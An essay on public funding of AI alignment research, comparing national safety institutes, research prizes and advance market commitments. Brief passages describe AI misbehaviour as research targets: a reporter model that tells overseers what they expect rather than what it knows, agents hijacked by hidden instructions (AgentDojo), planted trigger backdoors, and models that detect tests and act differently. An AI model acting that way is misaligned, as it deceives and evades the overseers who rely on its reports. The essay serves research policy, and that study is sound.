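A government can hire alignment researchers itself instead of giving grants to outside researchers. It then has to pay salaries every year, but its researchers are still there when the next model comes out, and they can do useful work that nobody would propose in a grant application.

The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, regularly measures how far the best models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed models at hacking. It found that the gap is now four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Showing that the gap was closing took repeated measurements, and an academic would struggle to win a grant for repeating last year's study. The institute also maintains Inspect, a free set of tools for testing models. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach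 Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Permanent staff can also help outside researchers, and few grantmakers have in-house teams that could do the same. Davidson (2025) reported, in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, that the institute offered support from its own alignment and control teams to projects in its grant programme, the Alignment Project.

The AI Security Institute also has resources that funding alone can't secure. It says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment, and access to leading models before their release. Under a research agreement, Google DeepMind shares some of its own models and data with the institute, and the two organisations study how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

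### Britain, the United States and Canada

| | UK | US | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | About C$10 million a year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Perhaps 20 to 25 in total | Funds many academics who work elsewhere |
| Legal footing | Part of a government department | Part of the Commerce Department | Government institute, with some research run by a charity |
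| Unreleased models | Companies share them voluntarily | Companies share them voluntarily | A grant brings no special access |
| Main work | Testing, with alignment and control teams | Testing and standards | Research on AI safety in general |

The American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP wants the centre to have 184 people and $84 million a year, or about $457,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million pays for an estimated 22 people.

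The British lead may grow. In October, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million but did not say over how many years (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the money is spread evenly over three years, the budget will rise by £40 million a year, or 60%.

Canada set up its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a government body, does some of the research. CIFAR, an independent charity, runs the rest and mostly pays academics. According to Davidson, CIFAR also contributed up to C$1 million to the Alignment Project. That is a tenth of the institute's average annual budget. Canada's model is a cheap way to start, but it is closer to a grant programme than a laboratory.

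Only the British institute clearly employs a sizeable team of its own to do alignment research, and it is hard to estimate how much of the institute's work this makes up. Alignment and control are two of the seven research areas it gives as examples. If it split its budget evenly among the seven, those two would get about £19 million a year, but testing probably gets more than an even share. DSIT, the institute's parent department, highlights that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

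Testing tends to crowd out research because tests have deadlines. If a company plans to release a model in two weeks, the institute has to test it now, while a study of how deception arises in training can wait. Ministers can also use test results immediately. An institute could protect its alignment team by giving it a separate budget and a rule against borrowing its staff for tests, though that rule would be hard to keep in an emergency.

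Testing does help research by giving companies a reason to cooperate with an institute, which finds dangerous flaws in their models for free. An institute that stopped testing might lose the access its alignment researchers need.

### Pay

In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (then about $190,000) a year. Anthropic was advertising research jobs at more than $300,000, plus shares that have since become far more valuable.

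The institute needed a special pay scale to offer even £145,000. More than half of that was a "technical talent allowance" added to an ordinary civil service salary. Pay of £150,000 or more has traditionally needed a Treasury minister's approval, which is probably why the scale stopped at £145,000.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has done well at bringing top technical people into government despite the low pay. The work is interesting, the access is unusual and nobody has to worry about a product. Many people will take a pay cut on those terms for two years, but fewer will do so for ten, particularly once they have children or a mortgage in London.

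The institute has already lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, to the nonprofit Resolution. Losing senior researchers does more harm than the salary gap would indicate, because junior researchers often join to work with a particular person.

Paying 100 technical staff an extra £150,000 each would cost £15 million a year, nearly a quarter of the current budget. That looks affordable next to the new £120 million. But the best paid would then earn almost £300,000, and ministers would have to defend paying dozens of officials more than the prime minister. Some of the money would also go to people who would have stayed anyway.

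Secondments are cheaper. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university or an eligible nonprofit for up to four years, and the home employer can keep paying the salary. However, the expert eventually leaves and takes their knowledge with them. The act also does not cover ordinary companies, which employ many of the best people. But this exclusion avoids a conflict of interest, since a researcher on loan from a frontier company would be judging the models of an employer they expected to return to.

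### Access that depends on goodwill

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from the British until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

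The administration withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. By then, the public had been using the new models for almost three weeks. The institute could have tested the public versions, but it had lost its chance to find a problem before release.

Losing access to a model for 17 days could do more damage to alignment research than to testing. A test might take a week or two, but a team studying how a model's aims change during training might need access to the model, its internal workings and its earlier versions for a year. If the company or its government cuts off access in month eight, the team may have nothing to publish.

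Britain could pass a law like the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models in order to evaluate them, and fine companies that refuse. But such a law would not clearly cover models that a company has not released, and it could not stop the US government from telling American companies to refuse. Britain could make early access a condition of selling there, though a company might respond by releasing its models in Britain later.

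A more modest remedy is a contract in which a company agrees to give a year's notice before ending access for a research project that has already started. Companies might well accept this for older models, which are less commercially sensitive.

### New names and new bosses

Dropping "Safety" from an institute's name is weak evidence of a retreat from alignment research. The British and American institutes both dropped the word after an election. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour took office, and the government said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. Five months later, the institute launched the Alignment Project.

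The American centre has been much less stable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In April 2026, the administration hired a new director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

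It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress started asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some critics told ABC News that political staff might alter or suppress its findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

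Both could be right. A centre that mostly advises the president might manage under this arrangement, but an alignment laboratory would not, because other researchers need to read its results and few good scientists will join a place where they may not be able to publish.

### Slow buying

Governments also take a long time to buy computers. Britain announced in September 2023 that Bristol would host Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for AI research, and the full machine opened in July 2025, which was quick by public standards. Edinburgh was supposed to get a larger machine, but the new government shelved it in August 2024 and revived it in June 2025.

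A frontier company's stock of compute can grow several-fold in two years, so a public machine may be well behind by the time it opens. Renting from a cloud provider is faster and lets an institute switch to newer chips. It costs more per hour, but that may be worth it for research with a deadline.

### An arm's-length body

Because the British institute is part of a department, a minister could close it, merge it or change its purpose without a vote in Parliament. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of ambitious research, has much stronger protection. Parliament created it through a 2022 law that prevents ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years. The law also exempts it from public procurement rules and freedom-of-information requests.

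An alignment institute with the same status could set its own pay and sign contracts faster. It would be only partly protected, because it would still depend on the government for its budget. It might also lose some influence, since companies may cooperate with the current institute partly because it works so closely with ministers and the intelligence services. An exemption from freedom-of-information requests is also more suitable for a funder than for a body whose claims the public has to trust.

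DSIT has recently moved in the opposite direction. It turned its broadband agency into an ordinary directorate in November 2025 and planned to absorb the UK Space Agency in April 2026.

### Laboratories that contractors run

The US government has long directed research at national laboratories without employing most of the researchers. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The government owns the site and equipment, sets the laboratory's mission and pays nearly all the costs. A university, nonprofit or company hires the staff, manages the work and earns a fee. The staff are not civil servants, so federal pay scales don't apply to them, although the department must approve the contractor's pay plans.

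The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bombs. The university ran it alone until 2006. The government has since changed the contractor twice, and most of the scientists kept their jobs each time, as they do when a new president takes office.

The laboratories have a strong scientific record. Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, discovered the top quark in 1995, and in 2022 a team at Lawrence Livermore achieved the first fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. These are selected successes, but the economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner studied the laboratories more systematically in "Reinventing Public R&D" (2001). They found that after reforms in the 1980s encouraged patenting, the laboratories gradually caught up with universities in patents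 per research dollar, and the quality of their patents did not fall. Patents are a poor measure of alignment research, but the study suggests that government laboratories need not be sluggish.

The costs are substantial too. When a group that included the university and the construction company Bechtel took over Los Alamos in 2006, the maximum yearly fee rose from about $8 million to about $79 million. Management did not obviously improve. In 2014, a drum of nuclear waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong kind of cat litter burst in an underground store in New Mexico, and the store closed for almost three years. The government cut the contractor's fee for that year by about 90%.

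Supervising contractors is hard. Congress's auditors have listed the department's contract management as high risk since 1990. In 2015, a commission set up by Congress reported that officials had gradually begun telling the laboratories how to do their work, when the officials should mostly have been deciding what work they wanted done.

The fee would be small for an alignment laboratory. The $79 million fee was about 3.5% of Los Alamos's budget, and the same percentage of $84 million would be about $3 million. Choosing the contractor would be harder than paying the fee, because a frontier company would have an obvious conflict of interest, and many universities and nonprofits take money from frontier companies or their shareholders.

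Arranging a contract could also take too long. The government announced in April 2003 that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition, and the new contractor took over in June 2006. A new laboratory with 100 people should be much quicker to arrange than one with about 10,000, especially if an existing organisation ran it. But if it took three years, most of the research could arrive too late. Using a contractor also wouldn't improve access, because companies could refuse a contractor as easily as a civil servant.

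### Proposals to enlarge public capacity

IFP calls its $84 million a minimum and notes that another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, has suggested $50–100 million. IFP cares even more about the American centre's independence and powers. It wants the centre to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place its own staff inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and how each company handles risk.

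Placing staff inside companies is probably the part most useful for alignment research. Officials who worked there every day would learn which problems the companies were neglecting, and a public research programme could then take those on. The officials might also become too friendly with their hosts, so the centre should move them between companies every year or so.

IFP also wants the centre to sign contracts with frontier companies, including subsidies for the compute that their alignment teams use. This looks like a poor use of a small budget. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, which is $84 million about every 18 hours. Any subsidy the centre could afford would add very little to that, and the company might cut its own spending on alignment compute in response. The same money would achieve much more if it paid for salaries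 or for compute for outsiders.

Most of IFP's other ideas for public research concern verification, meaning ways for companies or countries to check that others are keeping an agreement about AI. The centre and the industry would jointly lead a consortium to build the technology, with shared hardware for testing it and eventually a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri likewise suggest that the British institute work with ARIA to develop a research agenda for verification, or for ways to identify and trace AI agents. They also warn that becoming a research funder could overstretch the institute's staff. All this research could be valuable, but verifying that a company trained a model within agreed limits does not show that the model is aligned. A larger public institute would not necessarily do more alignment research unless some of its budget were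 reserved for it.

In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the centre harder to abolish or repurpose, but it would not guarantee the money, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides it in another. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

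### Why not pay nonprofits instead?

One could object that the government should instead fund independent nonprofits, which already do much of this work and can pay what they like. In October 2026, METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report while the American centre was publishing nothing. METR also has close access to Anthropic's internal tools, and no president can rename it or fire its director.

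This is a good argument against putting an alignment laboratory inside the American centre as it now stands, but a less convincing one against public institutes in general. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Some tests, such as whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, need secret information that governments share with few outsiders. And a government without its own experts would have trouble judging which nonprofits deserve the money, or how to respond when one reports a danger.

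The nonprofits have their own reason to want public money, since much of their income comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. But a nonprofit that got most of its income from one government would be almost as vulnerable to elections as a directorate is. Canada reduces that risk by having a charity with several funders run part of the national programme. A five-year agreement that let researchers decide what to publish would reduce it further.

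Suppose Congress added $74 million to the centre's current $10 million, but split the new money equally between the centre and nonprofits. At IFP's cost per person, the centre would grow from about 22 people to about 100, and the nonprofits could employ about 80 more. The centre could then concentrate on tests that need secret information, and nonprofits would do most of the alignment research, which an administration could not stop them from publishing.

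## Prizes for results

A funder who offers a prize instead of grants or salaries does not have to guess which team will succeed. Funders have offered prizes for alignment research since 2017, mostly with purses under $300,000. Some proposals from 2026 are for purses hundreds or thousands of times as large.

### How a prize works

The organiser of a prize has to decide the target, the judging rule, the prize money, the deadline and who owns the result. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted its customers' film ratings with at least 10% less error than its own software. A computer scored the entries on ratings the entrants had never seen, which left little room for dispute. The contest was to stay open for at least five years. The winners would keep ownership of their method but had to license it to Netflix and publish a description.

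*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of much larger safety prizes, recounts how three teams joined forces and won the Netflix Prize after three years. Even a perfectly clear target can differ slightly from what the funder needs. Netflix never used the full winning system, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. It did use two methods from the entry that won a $50,000 prize for the best progress in the first year.

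Ownership matters more in alignment than in film ratings, because a method the winner keeps secret protects only the winner's users. A funder should normally pay only if the winner publishes the method.

### The decision to enter

A team should enter if its chance of winning times the prize exceeds its costs, but that chance depends on how many others enter. Suppose each of n teams has a probability q of solving the problem, independently of the others, and the prize is equally likely to go to any team that solves it. Each team's chance of winning is then

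(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / n

With a $10 million prize, a cost of $1 million per team and q = 20%, the numbers are:

| Teams | Chance that somebody succeeds | Each team's chance of winning | Each team's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | $1 million |
| 5 | 67% | 13.4% | $340,000 |
| 8 | 83% | 10.4% | $40,000 |
| 9 | 87% | 9.6% | −$40,000 |

Eight teams will enter. If a solution is worth $15 million to everyone combined, that is three teams too many, because the last three spend $3 million to raise the chance of success by 16 percentage points, which is worth only $2.4 million. Doubling the prize to $20 million would attract 19 teams and raise the chance of success to 99%, but the 11 extra teams would spend another $11 million.

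The duplication is worse if the teams think alike. Eight teams that unknowingly tried the same idea would spend $8 million between them for a 20% chance of success.

### Falling numbers in the AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds from November 2017 to the end of 2018. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for it, and entrants could submit almost any new idea about aligning AI. The first round went so well that the organisers tripled the purse from $5,000 to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement*). But entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and then 10 (Sempere 2022, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*). The four rounds paid out $60,000 in total.

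Mowshowitz and Slepnev cited falling participation when they ended the contest in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*. In the comments, one of them said that the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that people rarely work for a chance of money. Some readers had stopped entering because the winners seemed to be established researchers who would have done the work anyway.

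That was partly true, but one winner was a student who had developed an idea in spare time during a chemistry project. Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round, probably would not have written the winning essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. The essay set out a research programme that Kosoy then pursued for years. The prize did cause some research, though a grant might have led Kosoy to do the same work without about 80 other people working unpaid.

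### 197 answers to one question

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, ran a contest on a much narrower problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows. For example, an AI might guard a diamond and predict what a security camera will show. If a thief feeds the camera a fake picture, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while the people watching think it is safe. Developers could train a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions, on cases where people know the answer. But the reporter might learn to say what a person watching the camera would believe, rather than what the AI knows.

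The centre kept a list of counterexamples, or ways a proposed training method could still produce a dishonest reporter. A proposal won a prize if it overcame every counterexample on the list. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change when the hidden facts change. They got at most an honourable mention, because a dishonest reporter could vary its answers at random.

The contest drew 197 proposals. It paid 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The centre was pleased with the quality and learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but it had already considered most of the approaches. Sixteen of the winning people or teams proposed the same basic strategy of rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI. This is an example of the duplication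 problem, although the centre could not have known beforehand how similar the ideas would be.

Nobody solved the problem. Later researchers seem to have used the problem more than the winning proposals, for example by training models to give false answers in certain situations and then trying to recover the true ones. The contest may also have helped to find alignment researchers, since two winners, Sam Marks and Adam Jermyn, later did alignment research at Anthropic.

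It was hard even to say who deserved the credit. According to a comment on *ELK first round contest winners*, one person who had won an earlier award for this problem thought they would have been half as likely to have the idea without reading a remark by Scott Viteri, and proposed giving Viteri 25% of the money. The figure comes from the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing credit that averages what a person adds over every order in which people could have joined. Viteri's remark adds nothing if it comes first and half the value if it comes second, so the average is a quarter. Few winners of a $10 million prize would offer to share it this way.

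### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 had stricter rules. Entrants had to submit tasks on which language models perform worse as they get larger, because such tasks might reveal flaws in how developers train the models. In one winning task, the model is instructed to write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models were more likely to write the famous ending instead.

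In *Inverse Scaling*, the organisers McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe several protections against bad entries. They tested each task on models that entrants could not use, in case it exploited a quirk of one company's models. They also paid people to check the answers, because an entrant could fake the effect by swapping "true" and "false" in an easy quiz. First-round entrants got feedback and could resubmit.

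The $250,000 prize pool consisted of a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. The judges received 99 submissions and awarded only 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in total. Many entries showed the effect but did not show convincingly that it would matter in the real world.

Within weeks of the deadline, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the winning tasks on models trained with about five times as much compute. On several tasks, performance started to improve again in the largest models, so the judges had been right to withhold the larger prizes.

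Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) took up the idea in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which tested whether models do worse when they reason for longer before answering. The prize-winning tasks showed little sign of this, so the researchers wrote new ones. In one, they told a model that it had two pieces of fruit, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many pieces it had. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

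### SafeBench and prizes for tools

SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety ran from March 2024 to early 2025, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, split into three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Entrants had to separate safety clearly from general ability, so a benchmark could not win if any more capable model would score better on it. They also had to publish their code and data unless the benchmark involved a dangerous ability.

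SafeBench's winners included AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through instructions hidden in the material it reads, and Cybench, a set of hacking problems. American government testers ran AgentDojo, and Anthropic has used Cybench on its models. But AgentDojo came out about three months after the contest opened, so its creators had probably started without the prize in mind. SafeBench was good at finding valuable work, though there is less evidence that it prompted much of that work.

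Large advertised prizes can also mislead entrants. AI Alignment Awards ran two contests, one on keeping AI systems open to correction and one on models that learn the wrong goal. It advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be $20,000 or less. The contests drew 118 submissions, and it paid seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Withholding the top prize when nobody has earned it is fair, but people who have seen this happen twice will put less work into the next contest.

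### Why spaceships and driverless cars were easier

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks in a craft that could carry three people. SpaceShipOne won it in 2004. That year, DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross 142 miles of desert. No car finished, so the agency doubled the prize for a second race in 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours.

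Anyone could tell whether these teams had succeeded. Instruments measured the altitude, and the second flight made it less likely that the first had been a fluke. DARPA revealed the route only about two hours before the start, so a team could not build a car that worked only on that course. Alignment prizes need something similar, such as hidden tests. But unlike the cars, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

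Supporters of prizes often cite the private money they attract. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million pursuing the Ansari prize, or $10 for every dollar of prize money. Companies in a later $100 million contest for removing carbon from the air raised $3.3 billion while it ran, or $33 per prize dollar.

These ratios do not measure how much spending the prizes caused. Some teams would have built spacecraft anyway, and the carbon companies could also raise money to sell carbon credits. The ratios count failed and duplicated work as a benefit, too. In the example above, rational teams spent only 80 cents per prize dollar, so a team that spends much more must want something else, such as publicity or a future business. SpaceShipOne cost at least twice what it won, but its technology could be licensed for space tourism. Most alignment research has no such customers, so a prize for it will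 probably have to cover more of the cost.

Governments have mostly used grants and contracts rather than prizes. CSET's *Federal Prize Competitions* counted 814 American government contests from 2010 to 2020, with prizes totaling about $243 million. That is less than 0.02% of the $1.3 trillion the government spent on research and development in that period.

### What $100 million could buy

Proposals from 2026 range from standing bounties of $50,000–$500,000 to a safety prize of more than $100 million. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes committing billions. Under its plan, a few million dollars would first go towards choosing targets. Researchers would give each target a value, and lawyers and economists would work out the rules. One example is a $1.2 billion prize for software that automatically traces how a model reaches its answers. Investors could then fund promising teams in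 return for a share of the prize, much as they fund start-ups.

It makes sense to spend money on the rules first. The essay describes an XPRIZE contest whose organisers changed the rules midway, and many teams then dropped out. Several finalists met the written standard, but the judges did not award a grand prize. A similar dispute with billions at stake would end in court.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, looked at prizes of up to $1 billion in a quick study in 2022. It estimated that seven famous $1 million prizes in mathematics had attracted about 7 million hours of work over 20 years, and guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that. This is 175,000 hours, which works out at

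$1 billion / 175,000 hours ≈ $5,700 an hour

A $100 million prize that attracted the same work would cost about $570 an hour. That estimate is mostly guesswork, and the funder pays nothing if nobody wins. According to the study, however, a $1 billion prize probably would not attract many more people, which is a good reason not to start with one that large. The study concludes that the main obstacle is the lack of a question that is worth that much money, that an outsider could answer and that a judge could check.

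Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 essay, that the best targets for prizes are mostly outside alignment. Delaney's first choice is hardware for verifying how companies use their compute, such as a device that lets a data centre run models but not train them. IFP also wants donors to fund verification prizes, with the American government's AI testing centre in charge. A bill described in *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Cory Booker's office, would have the National Science Foundation run AI prizes of at least $1 million each, but it is not specifically about safety.

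Delaney is pessimistic about writing technical rules for a prize for "solving alignment". A panel of researchers with different views could award the prize when they all agreed the problem was solved. But their agreement might come too late to matter, and the prize would pay nothing for the many smaller advances on the way.

Small bounties look more promising. A funder could pay $100,000 for repeating an important experiment on a different model, whether or not the original result held up. It could also hide something in a model and pay whoever finds it. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a secret trigger that changed a model's behaviour. The organisers knew the answer, so judging was easy, but a method that finds a planted trigger may still miss a flaw that arose naturally. For $10 million, a funder could offer 50 bounties averaging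 $200,000, so a badly written rule for one bounty would waste only about a fiftieth of the money.

Delaney also sees an advantage in paying later, because a donor's investments might double in the meantime. A reader replied that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values $2 million next year no more than $1 million today.

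### Gaming, secrecy and the cost of entering

A large prize gives people a strong reason to satisfy the rules without doing what the rules were meant to reward. Hidden tests help, as in the Inverse Scaling Prize, and an expert panel can refuse to pay for an obvious trick. But with a panel, entrants may write whatever they think the judges like. The Alignment Research Center admitted that its judges made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Such judging is tolerable for a $5,000 prize, but the organisers of a $50 million prize should publish worked examples of winning and losing entries and let entrants appeal to someone outside the panel.

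Contests also discourage sharing, because a team that publishes a half-finished or failed method may help a rival win. Delaney suggests paying for partial results on condition that the team shares them, as Netflix did with its yearly progress prizes. This also reduces duplication, since other teams can build on a published step instead of repeating it.

The cost of entering excludes many good researchers. In the eight-team example, each team has a 90% chance of losing $1 million, a loss that a frontier company can easily afford but a graduate student cannot. Investors could take on the risk, but they will prefer teams that already look impressive. Seed grants are a better answer. Harms's *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a fund that divides at least $200,000 roughly equally between prizes and grants for research on AI that accepts correction. The typical grant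 is $5,000 to $35,000, enough to start a project that might later win a prize.

Seed grants bring back some of the work that prizes were supposed to avoid, because somebody has to choose the recipients. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that the fund's first grant round attracted requests for about $2.5 million and could pay $132,000.

Delaney proposes a contest to build a monitor that catches harmful actions by a stronger model, with a limit on how much compute the monitor may use. If all entrants work on the same public model under the same compute limit, a rich company has less of an advantage. These rules would not help with research that needs a company's unreleased models.

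A bigger prize may not attract better people. In the comments on the forum copy of *AI safety prizes* (2026), one reader argued that prize organisers overrate money and underrate finding entrants, giving quick feedback and making it easy to take part. The reader suggested a yearly "Nobel prize for AI safety", valued mainly for its prestige. Another replied that money can help to create prestige. This is probably true, since newspapers rarely report on a $5,000 prize.

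### Paying for work already done

A funder can also reward useful research after it appears, without announcing a target first. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes payments of $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers, with more than $60,000 planned for December. The judge can see the finished work, nobody has to write an application, and a good idea that no one had thought to ask for can still win. However, a surprise payment can affect only later work, and only if people expect more such payments. Harms hopes to make the prizes regular and large but cannot promise that the fund will continue. A 10% chance of $14,000, the sum one winner received in September, has an expected value of $1,400, which will not pay for much research. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a more dependable version, in which juries would judge each year's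 work annually for the next ten years and award $10 million each time. Covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. This version could reward work whose value took years to become clear, but most researchers cannot wait ten years to be paid.

### When AI can prove the theorem

AI can now prove hard theorems, so prizes for formally stated problems have become easier to win. Entries are also easy to judge if entrants must write their proofs in a language that a computer can check. Otherwise, judges may receive more entries than they can check. OpenAI's collection of mathematics already lists 719 manuscripts. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation committed $15 million to pay mathematicians to evaluate research produced by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

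Cheaper proofs also attract more entrants. If an attempt costs $50,000 of compute instead of $1 million, the $10 million prize in the earlier example attracts about 200 teams. Many would run the same few models on the same problem, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and most of the effort would be wasted. A funder with a precise statement to prove should probably run the models itself first and offer a prize only if they fail.

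The hard part is then choosing the right statement to prove. Suppose a funder offers $10 million for a training method and a proof that the reporter it produces correctly answers every question whose answer a person could check. A reporter that only says what a person would believe also meets this condition. The funder would have to pay for a valid proof even though the reporter could still say the diamond was safe after it had been stolen.

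The funder could therefore pay people to write statements and find counterexamples to them before offering anything for a proof. A counterexample would be a system that satisfies the statement but plainly misbehaves. A computer could check that the system satisfies the statement, and people could usually see the misbehaviour once someone had pointed it out. AI could do much of the search for counterexamples. The funder could spend $1 million of the $10 million on ten statements at $50,000 each and 25 counterexamples at $20,000 each. It would offer the other $9 million for a proof only once a statement had survived, say, six months of attempts to find a counterexample. Nobody yet knows how to write such a statement about honesty for a large model, so the first rounds might produce only counterexamples.

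## Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product, or to top up its price, once it exists and meets a set specification. Unlike a prize, which pays for a winning result whether or not anybody uses it, a commitment usually pays the supplier gradually, as people choose to buy the product. Donors first tried this on a large scale with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis.

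### The $1.5 billion vaccine fund

In 2007, the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children in developing countries every year. A vaccine had been available in the United States since 2000, but poor countries could not afford it, and it did not cover some strains common there. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to get better vaccines to those countries. Gavi, an international partnership that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

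The specification, called a target product profile, set the minimum requirements for a vaccine, and an independent committee decided whether each vaccine met them. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, then invited manufacturers to make offers. A manufacturer had to promise to supply a fixed number of doses every year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses. A company that promised a quarter of the 200 million doses needed each year would get a quarter of the fund.

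The countries using the vaccine paid part of the $3.50 per dose (the poorest paid 20 cents), and Gavi paid the rest. Gavi's share was much larger than the better-known $1.5 billion. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011) calculated in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* that it would come to $6.3 billion if manufacturers supplied all 200 million doses a year for ten years.

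### What one supplier could earn

The British drug company GSK signed one of the first two contracts in March 2010. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, it promised 30 million doses a year for up to ten years, which was 15% of the target. Its share of the fund was therefore

15% × $1.5 billion = $225 million

At $3.50 a dose, that was enough to top up the first 64.3 million doses:

| Doses | Price per dose | Payment |
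|---|---|---|
| First 64.3 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Other 235.7 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| All 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

GSK would have received slightly less in practice, because it cut its lower price to $3.05 from 2017.

Very little of this money was certain. GSK had to supply up to 30 million doses a year if countries wanted them, but UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20% of that amount in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. If no country had wanted the vaccine, UNICEF would still have bought 13.5 million doses for $94.5 million, about 7% of the full sum.

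### What the fund achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and manufacturers were supplying enough for more than 50 million children a year. The older vaccine had reached the first Gavi-supported country nine years after it reached rich countries, a delay that almost disappeared with the new ones. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) cites an estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives.

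It is unclear how many of those lives the commitment saved. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a short introduction to the idea, credits it with saving all 700,000 and with speeding up the vaccines by about five years. But the first two vaccines in the scheme, one from GSK and one from Wyeth (which Pfizer later bought), were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. The final evaluation that Gavi published found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on vaccines already in development, but it did find that manufacturers had expanded supply because they were more confident of selling the doses.

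MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) is harsher. The medical charity argues that poor countries lacked a vaccine because of its price, not a lack of research, so the donors chose the wrong disease to test research incentives. Pfizer and GSK got 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute of India, which later offered a vaccine at $2 a dose, got 5%. Supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses from 2012 to 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF thinks a lower price might have been enough, but the people who set the price did not know what the vaccines cost to make.

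Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the scheme, accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it, and that at least one company would probably have taken less than $3.50. They argue that offering too little would have been a much worse mistake than offering too much. In one of their calculations, a price of $2 would not have been worth offering even if there were only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse it, though that figure depends on what else the money could have bought.

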